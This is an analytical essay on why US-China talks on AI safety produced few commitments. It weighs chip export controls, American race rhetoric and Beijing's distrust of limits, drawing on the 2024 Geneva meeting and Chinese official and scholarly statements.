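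The claim that China is not racing to AGI also weakens this explanation. If Chinese planners think of AI as something like electricity, an American essay about permanent dominance through superintelligence may seem strange to them but not urgent. They could resent its hostility without treating it as a reason to avoid safety talks.

There is little direct evidence of how Chinese officials read these texts. Transformer calls *Situational Awareness* widely read, but names no Chinese official who responded to it or to Amodei's essay. Chinese experts have objected more clearly to race talk in general, which Xiao Qian and the Tsinghua centre both described as an obstacle to trust. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, says that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". None of them speaks for the government, and Xiao also objected to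 the chip controls.

### Chinese advocates of safety rules

American race talk may also affect arguments among Chinese officials and experts. One example comes from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Transformer, one Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

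This is an anecdote about one unnamed person, which Transformer published the following year. It does not show whether the participant influenced policy or whether officials dropped or weakened a rule. Safety advocates who are losing an argument at home might also overstate a foreign document's importance, especially to a sympathetic American. But the complaint is specific, and it concerns an official plan, which Chinese opponents of regulation could quote more effectively than a private essay.

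Opponents of SB 1047 argued that a safety law in California would help China, and a Chinese company could likewise argue that a testing requirement in Beijing would help the United States. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that officials and companies in both countries reason this way, treating every month of extra speed as worth more to national security than the protection regulation would provide. He says this limits what each government will require at home and reduces international coordination to weak declarations of principle.

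A setback for Chinese safety advocates at home would probably make it harder for Chinese officials to promise limits on Chinese developers, since they could not easily offer Washington a rule that their own ministries had rejected. They could still attend meetings and describe the risks of AI, as they have done. The threat-rhetoric explanation therefore fits the lack of commitments better than it fits Geneva, where the Chinese delegation turned to the chip controls. It also has to explain why official concern about safety grew in China until at least mid-2024, while Americans were already talking about a race.

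Talk of an AI race also makes contact with Chinese experts politically riskier for Americans. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that politicians like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. If such attacks discourage contact, cooperation can stall even when Beijing is willing.

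### Persuading Washington

The rhetoric may have mattered most as a cause of the chip controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, warned about China and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The first broad rule followed in October 2022, and Transformer links several of the people behind it to the commission and to research institutes concerned with the risks of AI. On this account, Beijing is reacting to the harm the controls cause, but American officials would not have adopted them without the threat narrative.

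Transformer's account is strongest for the later controls. It reports that worry about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's policy towards China. But it also reports that this worry grew among senior officials after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first rule. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote later still, so they could have influenced only the controls of December 2024 and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. Only older claims, about China's ambitions and the military uses of AI, could have helped produce the first rule in 2022.

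Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and a Georgetown University centre, two of the organisations that Transformer says shaped the Biden administration's thinking. This makes that part of the account somewhat more credible, because an outlet has little to gain from criticising its funder's other projects.

But race talk does not always lead to tighter controls. The second Trump administration kept talking about winning, while some of its officials argued for selling more chips. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, said that victory meant the world would run on "the American technology stack, rather than China's". Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Washington later let the company sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this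 as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

Views on the controls depend partly on what people think the race is for. If the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others for good, it makes sense to deny China the compute to get there. If countries win by having others adopt their technology, controls lose customers to competitors. According to The Wire China, the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor but kept the zero-sum framing. So the belief that reaching AGI first brings lasting dominance is more likely to have caused the controls than race talk in general.

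### Keeping the controls and dropping the rhetoric

Aschenbrenner's position, which he called "AGI realism", holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Some critics reject it but accept the chip controls, and their argument separates the effects of the controls from those of the rhetoric more directly than most. They think Washington can keep dangerous capabilities from China while working with Beijing on safety. They blame much of the harm on talk of American dominance, because it gives China a reason to develop AI faster and outside any shared rules.

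Those who blame threat rhetoric can point to cases where governments restricted technology and cooperated at the same time. During the Cold War, Western countries limited sales of military technology to the Soviet Union, yet an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975. Governments in the Australia Group have coordinated export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985, and China has still remained an important part of the world's biotechnology industry. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They recommend sharing AI safety methods in the same way, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its systems.

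If this argument is right, Washington could keep the controls, describe them as narrow precautions, and find Beijing easier to deal with. If the controls are the main cause, better language would achieve little, because Chinese companies still couldn't buy the chips. But the critics accept that tighter controls can also raise tensions and encourage China to build its own supply chain. They would prefer controls aimed at the most dangerous uses of AI to an attempt to hold back Chinese technology as a whole.

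The existing rules would be hard to present as narrow, since they cover civilian as well as military buyers. The Cold War examples also support the argument less than they seem to. American and Soviet leaders denounced each other in public for decades and still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, which suggests that hostile words need not prevent an agreement either.

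## The case that Beijing would have been reluctant anyway

Some Americans who dealt with China on AI under President Biden say Beijing was cautious because Chinese officials doubted that runaway AI was a pressing danger and distrusted limits proposed by a stronger rival. Beijing may also have had another motive, since it has broken off talks on shared dangers to protest about Taiwan. If these motives were strong enough, the AI talks would have gone badly even without chip export controls or American writing about winning a race.

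### Doubts about runaway AI

In May 2026 Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning they were less convinced that AGI was near and would transform everything. He said they therefore found American warnings about loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading in China. Four people who attended the Geneva talks gave the newspaper a similar account of the Chinese delegation.

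Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at CSIS, told the newspaper that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races". Chinese officials who cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI might have had little to say about superintelligence regardless of US chip policy.

But finding one danger abstract does not make a government unwilling to discuss others. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan called the existential questions about AI "too imponderable at the moment". He said he took them seriously but felt better able to deal with nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. He had still helped start the AI talks. Chinese officials who shared his outlook could have discussed hacking or biological weapons in Geneva, and perhaps they did to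 some extent. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan wrote that the two sides identified critical areas of risk there that needed further work. The party document of July 2024, which called for a system to oversee AI safety, also shows that Chinese leaders were not indifferent to safety in general.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the indifference was sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had not chosen to fall behind. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. He also said the heads of leading Chinese laboratories were complaining about their lack of compute even before Mythos, and that some thought they might never catch up.

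Remler's evidence concerns engineers and executives in 2026, who may think differently from the diplomats who went to Geneva two years earlier. Sheehan described a broader American suspicion that China's emphasis on practical uses might hide an AGI programme, but the newspaper reported that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to companies at face value.

If Remler is right, though, the chip controls may have partly caused the indifference. A government whose companies cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to steer them towards applications, and to tell foreigners that it never cared much about the frontier. But Chinese laboratories would probably have had less compute than their American rivals even without the controls, because they had less money to spend on it. Sheehan pointed out that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies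 that had gone public were valued at about $20 billion.

There is also no earlier meeting to compare with Geneva, where the two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in May 2024, nineteen months after the October 2022 rule. Chinese officials may have found loss of control abstract, but nobody knows how they would have responded to the same American presentation if Washington had still allowed sales of the best chips to China.

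### Why a country that is behind distrusts limits

Sullivan also said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. His best example is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He wrote that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who disagreed, yet the two governments negotiated for more than a year before agreeing on it. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China also had to consider whether to differ from Moscow in public.

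This delay is some of the better evidence for a cause other than chips or rhetoric, because the statement would not have reduced China's compute or slowed any Chinese laboratory. The evidence is still imperfect, because the chip controls were in force for most or all of the negotiation and may have made Beijing more suspicious even of a proposal unrelated to chips.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published in May 2026 shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Chris McGuire argues that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He thinks they would treat any agreement to limit China's AI as a form of arms control, which they regard with extreme scepticism. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and before that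 was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

According to McGuire, prominent strategists in China's armed forces see arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to keep their lead. They have also claimed that Soviet concessions in negotiations with Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also says that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In his account, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but in 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline and to limit nuclear tests. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he gives no examples.

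Beijing's statements about nuclear weapons support the part of his argument about scepticism. During Trump's first term, before the United States restricted chip sales to China as a whole, Washington pressed China to join talks on a successor to New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads. Beijing replied that it would join only if the United States cut its arsenal to match China's much smaller one, according to the Tanzanian newspaper Mwananchi's *China rejects new US invite to join nuclear talks*. *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian gave much the same reason in 2026, saying that the countries' nuclear forces were on completely different scales. Two days later New START expired, and China said it would not join nuclear talks "at this stage", according to AFP's *China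 says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'* (2026).

Washington may bear some of the blame for the lack of nuclear talks. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* found no indication that Trump's team had proposed talks with China on nuclear risks or arms control since he returned to office in 2025. The association, an American group that promotes arms control, thought a serious offer would be for talks without Russia. It also noted that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty obliges China to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. But China raised its objection about unequal arsenals before the broad chip rule existed, so the controls cannot have created it.

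### Catching up and the controls

McGuire writes that the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but mainly to gain access to the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the Geneva talks, where Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls to an American team of technical experts.

That evidence fits the chip explanation equally well, since Chinese officials would have sounded much the same in Geneva whether their grievance was sincere or a bargaining tactic. In either case, they could use a safety meeting to seek the removal of the controls only because Washington had imposed them. It is hard to tell from McGuire's argument what they would have talked about otherwise.

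China's wish to catch up before accepting limits also depends partly on the controls. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and that American controls have materially slowed its progress. He thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If he is right, Washington partly determines how far behind China is, and so how much Beijing would give up by accepting limits now. Even without the controls, China would have trailed in 2022, as its 2017 plan to become a world leader by 2030 implied, so it would probably still have had some of this distrust.

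Sullivan and McGuire have reasons to prefer an explanation based on Beijing's habits. Both served in the administration that imposed the controls. Sullivan said in another podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, that he had taken responsibility for following technology issues, including the chip controls, and that his team had considered the risk of Chinese retaliation beforehand. McGuire wants the controls tightened. If the controls damaged the AI talks that the same administration was trying to start, both men would have to count that damage against a policy they support.

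Both men acknowledge the Chinese complaints. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the Chinese object to the controls "at great length" and call them containment. His remark about traps also supports the argument that the controls are to blame, since a government that has just lost access to advanced chips has a new reason to suspect the next American proposal.

### McGuire's prediction

McGuire thinks Washington has three ways to change Beijing's attitude. It could loosen export controls and hope China keeps its side of an agreement. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightens Chinese leaders as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet ones. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead is so wide that China wants limits on American AI for its own protection. He recommends the last, along with a dialogue only about safety, not export controls.

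He expects Beijing to accept an agreement in that situation because even modest limits on American AI would make China safer. He also expects it to comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating. The second prediction assumes a great deal about future AI, since he also writes that nobody could verify an agreement with China today.

China's record on nuclear weapons, which McGuire uses to show that Beijing distrusts limits, also counts against his prediction. The United States has far more nuclear warheads than China, and Chinese officials cite that gap as their reason for staying out of negotiations. If they reasoned the same way about AI, they would have more reason to refuse with the United States two years ahead than eight months ahead. McGuire could reply that leaders may tolerate an old and stable threat but not one that grows every few months, and that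 in his scenario the United States would accept limits too. But if Chinese leaders believed that more chips would let them catch up, they might prefer to spend heavily on a domestic supply.

The prediction is hard to test until the American lead widens as much as McGuire wants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published during the Washington summit of September 2026, he still called a deal "extremely unlikely today". In November the two governments were still talking about AI as Washington tightened the chip rules, but the talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

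### Taiwan and the suspended talks

Beijing's habit of linking one dispute to another also predates the broad chip controls. In July 2021 Jonathan Pershing, an adviser to the American climate envoy John Kerry, told American lawmakers that climate talks and human rights were matters "we can separate out", CNN (2021) reported. At the start of September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too, according to an official Chinese account in China Daily (2021). McGuire advises keeping export controls out of the AI talks, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, but Beijing rejected that kind of separation over climate more than a year before the October 2022 rule.

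In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs, according to *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The ministry gave only Pelosi's visit as the reason, and the broad chip rule came two months later.

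The climate talks resumed after the chip rule. On 14 November 2022, five weeks after the rule, Biden said that Xi had agreed to restart them (Associated Press, *China, US To Resume Climate Talks Halted After Pelosi Trip*, 2022). An analyst told Climate Home that Beijing had not officially announced an end to the suspension (Climate Home News, *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*). But whatever resentment the rule caused, it did not stop Xi from agreeing to talk about climate change.

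China also cited Taiwan as its reason for suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. The two governments had held their first formal talks on the subject in almost five years in November 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. That was about three weeks after Washington tightened the chip rules. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China would "hold off" on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024)). In June alone, Washington had approved $300 million in parts for Taiwan's fighter aircraft and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, as Liang (2024) reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*.

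Asked about chips at the same press conference, Lin condemned American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chip sales to China, but did not connect it to the nuclear talks. When he explained the suspension, he also accused the United States of other, unnamed acts that had damaged mutual trust. Gregory Kulacki, who follows East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks these went well beyond arms sales. His *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (2024) lists tariffs, American military activity near China and restrictions on Chinese access to critical technologies. *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly cites analysts who criticised American efforts to contain China's development. Chips may therefore have added to the general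 distrust behind the suspension.

Even before the June arms sales, Beijing may also have wanted to avoid the nuclear talks. Lin was answering a question about American complaints that China had declined another round and had not replied properly to American proposals. Kulacki writes that American participants in the November 2023 meeting hoped to learn more about China's nuclear forces, and that a senior American official complained that they had learned nothing new. A government that does not want to reveal such information can use an arms sale as an excuse to stop talking. Chinese officials could have used the chip controls in the same way in the AI talks.

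However, Beijing did not suspend the AI talks along with the nuclear ones. Sullivan met Wang outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, six weeks after Lin's announcement. Wang told him that the United States should stop arming Taiwan and end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology. They still agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) also mentions next steps on AI safety and risk, and reports that Sullivan insisted Washington would continue to prevent the use of advanced American technology against its security.

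Anger about Taiwan or technology did not always lead Beijing to withhold talks, since it agreed to discuss AI. Perhaps it wanted the AI talks more than the nuclear ones, in which Washington was asking China to disclose secrets about its weapons. That would fit McGuire's claim that China had long sought an AI dialogue. But the August agreement set no date, and the second round did not take place before Biden left office. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it", so Washington shares responsibility for the gap that followed.

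Taiwan continued to affect the relationship under Trump. In February 2026 Beijing privately warned Washington that approving an arms sale to Taiwan, potentially worth $20 billion, could derail Trump's planned trip to China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The two presidents later discussed AI at the summit that the warning had put at risk.

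## Geneva in 2024 and what China says it objects to

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and Wang Yi seemed serious there about wanting an emergency channel for AI between Beijing and Washington. In April 2024 Wang and Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, agreed to hold a first formal meeting, which took place in Geneva on 14 May.

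The officials talked behind closed doors. Outsiders know about the meeting from American briefings beforehand, the short summary each government published afterwards, and participants' recollections from up to two years later.

### The American briefing

American officials set low expectations for the talks. One told reporters that they would concentrate on "risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems" and would not aim at any particular result, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). An official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint research, and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", the South African news site BusinessLIVE reported. Beijing still sent a delegation, though it could read before the meeting that the US would not ease chip controls in Geneva.

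The briefing also made it difficult to keep the chip controls out of the talks. The official who spoke to Radio Free Asia said that China was rapidly deploying AI for civilian and military purposes, in many cases in ways that undermined American and allied security. He said that Washington had "taken targeted actions to address those risks" and would repeat its concerns about Beijing's use of AI. These actions presumably included the chip rules, which BIS had justified on the same military grounds, so a Chinese delegate could have raised the rules in reply without changing the subject.

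Reuters had reported earlier that month that the administration also planned guardrails to keep the most advanced American AI models from China and Russia. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times brought this up in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Xiao Qian's later advice to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue would apply here, although the participants' accounts do not mention the Reuters report.

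### The delegations and their summaries

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls.

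Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was their Chinese counterpart. His delegation included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration (China's internet regulator) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

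Each government then published a readout, or summary, of the meeting. The table compares the White House readout with Geopolitechs' translation of the one Yang's department posted on WeChat.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risk | The two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management | The two sides presented their views on AI risks and governance, and both recognised that AI poses risks |
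| Development | Developing and developed countries alike should benefit from AI | The two sides described how they use AI to support the economy and society |
| Rules | Washington wants to keep building global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should lead, and China will work with others, including the United States |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
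| Next steps | Keep communication open as part of managing competition | Carry out what the two presidents agreed at Woodside |

The White House reported its complaint about China's misuse of AI but did not mention export controls, while the Foreign Ministry reported its complaint about export controls but did not mention the accusation of misuse. The Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) describes the statements as a hint of the tension between the two governments.

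The Chinese complaint is one sentence, after longer passages on risk, beneficial AI and the United Nations, and it does not mention chips. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, interprets the sentence as a clear reference to export controls. That is the most likely meaning, but Keaten and Chan also note that Biden restricted American investment in China's AI industry in August 2023, so the ministry could have meant several measures at once.

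### What participants said later

Two years later, four people who had attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. They said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as "almost theoretical" and soon turned to export controls. McGuire's account is harsher, contrasting Washington's experts with Beijing's complaining diplomats. People familiar with the discussions told Geopolitechs that the Americans had similar complaints after the meeting.

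Other writers describe a mismatch between the two sides more than a refusal. MacCarthy and Schonander think the conversation drifted into politics and trade because technical experts faced foreign policy officials. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

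The claim about the delegations is only partly right. Beijing did not send only diplomats, since the White House readout lists four Chinese agencies that deal with science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The Americans may still be right about the individuals who attended, because a diplomat led the group and a science ministry can send a generalist. But the two Americans in charge came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and neither government's readout names the technical experts on either side.

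The "high hopes" are hard to reconcile with the briefing, in which officials promised only an exchange of views. The Americans may have privately hoped for more than they announced. They may also remember the day as more disappointing than it was because the second round never happened.

The meeting's main subject is also uncertain. The official who briefed reporters said it would emphasize advanced systems, while MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military applications. If military uses took up much of the day, China's turn to export controls was less abrupt than it sounds, because Washington defends the controls as a way to slow the Chinese military.

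None of these accounts comes from a named Chinese participant, and nearly all the named people are former American officials. The more favourable descriptions do not balance these accounts, because they appear to rest largely on official statements, which governments write to sound polite. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls the tone of the talks fairly positive. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that both governments expressed satisfaction, and ICAS (2024), the newsletter of the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, calls the discussions "cordial".

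The American and Chinese accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. The Chinese readout confirms that Yang's delegation protested American restrictions. It also reports that both sides presented their views on risk, and Sullivan, who did not oppose the American version, wrote that they identified critical areas for further work. So the Chinese delegation probably discussed risk, but not the risks that mattered most to the Americans.

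Unofficial exchanges offer similar evidence. Track II dialogues bring together scholars and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in them, reports that Chinese participants use "AI safety" mainly for practical problems such as model registration, content rules, chatbots that imitate people, and copyright in training data. They also use it for American chip restrictions. American participants mean future systems that deceive people or escape control. A Chinese official who raises chip restrictions could therefore believe he is discussing AI safety while the Americans believe he is avoiding it.

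### A complaint, not a stated condition

China went to Geneva without relief from the controls, so it had not made relief a condition for talking. The first broad rule was nineteen months old by then, Washington had tightened it seven months earlier, and U.S. officials had just announced that it was not negotiable. In August 2024 Wang agreed to a second round on the same terms. China did not later make relief a condition for reopening the channel either. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the two governments to revive the dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

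It is less clear whether China made relief from chip controls a condition for progress once talks had begun. The Chinese readout contains no such condition. In Lima, six months after Geneva, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Washington did not loosen its chip rules in return. But that commitment required China to give up little in AI, so it does not show that Beijing would accept limits on its companies' models without getting something in exchange.

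Singer comes closest to giving evidence that China set a condition for talks. He writes that a deal involving "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024, and that the Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted the controls lifted. This suggests that somebody raised the deal that year, but he does not say who proposed it, in what form, or whether it came up in Geneva. If Chinese delegates did propose it in private, they were asking for a concession, and they did not leave when the Americans refused.

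Beijing did demand looser chip controls elsewhere. In August 2025, with a 12 August deadline approaching, it asked Washington to relax them as part of a broader trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Trade talks were a better place for this demand than Geneva because China could offer things Washington wanted and the American side had not declared the subject closed. The public record from Geneva supports only a formal protest, though the delegation probably also hoped for concessions.

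### Barriers and coercive measures

China's most formal statement on AI rules, the Global AI Governance Initiative, predates the Geneva meeting. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the chip controls. The text is long and general, so officials must have written most of it before they saw the new rule. One of the eleven proposals in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) deals directly with restrictions. In it, China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a common diplomatic term for sanctions.

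An American safety researcher could support many of the other proposals. China calls for a testing system based on risk levels, for AI that "always remains under human control", and for major countries to be cautious about military uses. It also wants countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available as open source. The text does not make the safety proposals conditional on the removal of barriers.

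A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the Initiative on the day Xi announced it. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) repeats the objection to ideological lines and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries, but omits the sentence about supply chains and coercive measures. One press answer is weak evidence of the ministry's priorities, though it does show that the ministry could present its position on AI without mentioning sanctions, even on the day after a new chip rule.

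Chips are more prominent in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis of the Beijing summit by three research assistants at the university's centre for AI governance. They call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Of the Chinese texts, this one comes closest to linking chips to the talks, but it does not make chips a condition for them. They expect the two governments to keep communicating, and they see a willingness in China to discuss AI safety.

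They also object to the terms of the sales Washington does allow. Washington had agreed by then to let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Its rules gave the American government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build important computing systems on supplies it considers insecure. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when they wrote in late May 2026. They blamed the American terms, while Trump said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own.

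Both explanations may be true. According to the same analysis, Chinese-made AI chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025, so Beijing had less reason to accept terms it disliked. The three research assistants do not speak for the government, and their article reads like a university explaining official policy. But if they are right about Beijing's view, selling China somewhat older chips under American supervision would not remove the grievance.

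### Race talk and national security

Chinese scholars object to the language of an AI race more openly than officials do. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy discussions in Washington. In another article, summarised by AI Safety in China, she argues that the race narrative hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other and weakens the incentive to make systems safe.

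The Global Times reported two scholars' reactions to the Geneva meeting. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, said that the United States tended to "weaponize AI" to preserve its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that Washington distrusted China's progress and restricted key technologies because it saw AI as a crucial area of strategic competition.

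Chinese officials object to rhetoric mainly when it justifies restrictions. According to Thorbecke's (2026) Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Xi said in July 2026 that the world must keep AI under human control, and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state television, has cautioned that Washington may use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. Thorbecke's explanation is that Chinese officials fear Washington will use "AI safety" as it has already used "national security", to defend blacklists and export controls.

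Cai Cuihong, a deputy director of the Fudan centre, makes a similar point in the article translated by AI Safety in China. She accepts cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, but does not want "AI security" to become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

These statements suggest that Beijing cares less about American essays predicting victory than about officials who use the same idea to write regulations. But the statements are limited evidence, because foreign ministries respond to other governments' acts and have little reason to complain about a blog post, even one their ministers have read. Scholars are freer to discuss the mood in Washington, and those who want cooperation may find it more tactful to criticise rhetoric than policy.

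### Who writes the rules

Chinese officials also object to being left out when others set the rules. In the Initiative, Beijing asks for equal rights to develop AI for every country "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", a larger voice for developing countries, and UN discussions on an international body to govern AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu repeated the demand in New York in September 2025, calling for equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

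Some of this is ordinary diplomacy, because a country that leads a large group of developing states benefits from giving the United Nations more power. Keaten and Chan note that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. But the demand is also relevant to talks between the two governments. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone. She wants an exchange in which both sides contribute, for example on how to report incidents and evaluate models.

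Remarks by American officials give the complaint some support. The Fudan paper cites an interview in which Bessent said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", which the paper interprets as an attempt to set global norms. Bessent also said that Washington could hold the talks because it was ahead, which did not suggest that the two countries would write the rules together.

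Geopolitechs reports that Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogues ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no federal AI law. China has a detailed set of AI regulations, and some Chinese experts think Washington should regulate its own companies before it lectures others. Americans reply that state laws such as California's and existing consumer protection rules already apply to AI.

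Some Chinese worries have little to do with chips or race talk. Joint testing of a model might require access to its weights, code or training data, and Chinese experts fear that American testers would collect intelligence on Chinese companies. An arrangement between only the United States and China could also weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Many in China also doubt that an American promise would last, since Congress or a later president could reverse it and then accuse China of failing to comply. Easing the chip controls would not address the first two worries, and the third would make Beijing doubt that the easing would last.

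### The case for trading chips for safety

Singer defines "chips for safety" as a deal in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips and China makes stronger commitments on AI safety. The arguments for such a deal come from the American policy debate. Neither the Geneva readout nor the Global AI Governance Initiative contains such an offer.

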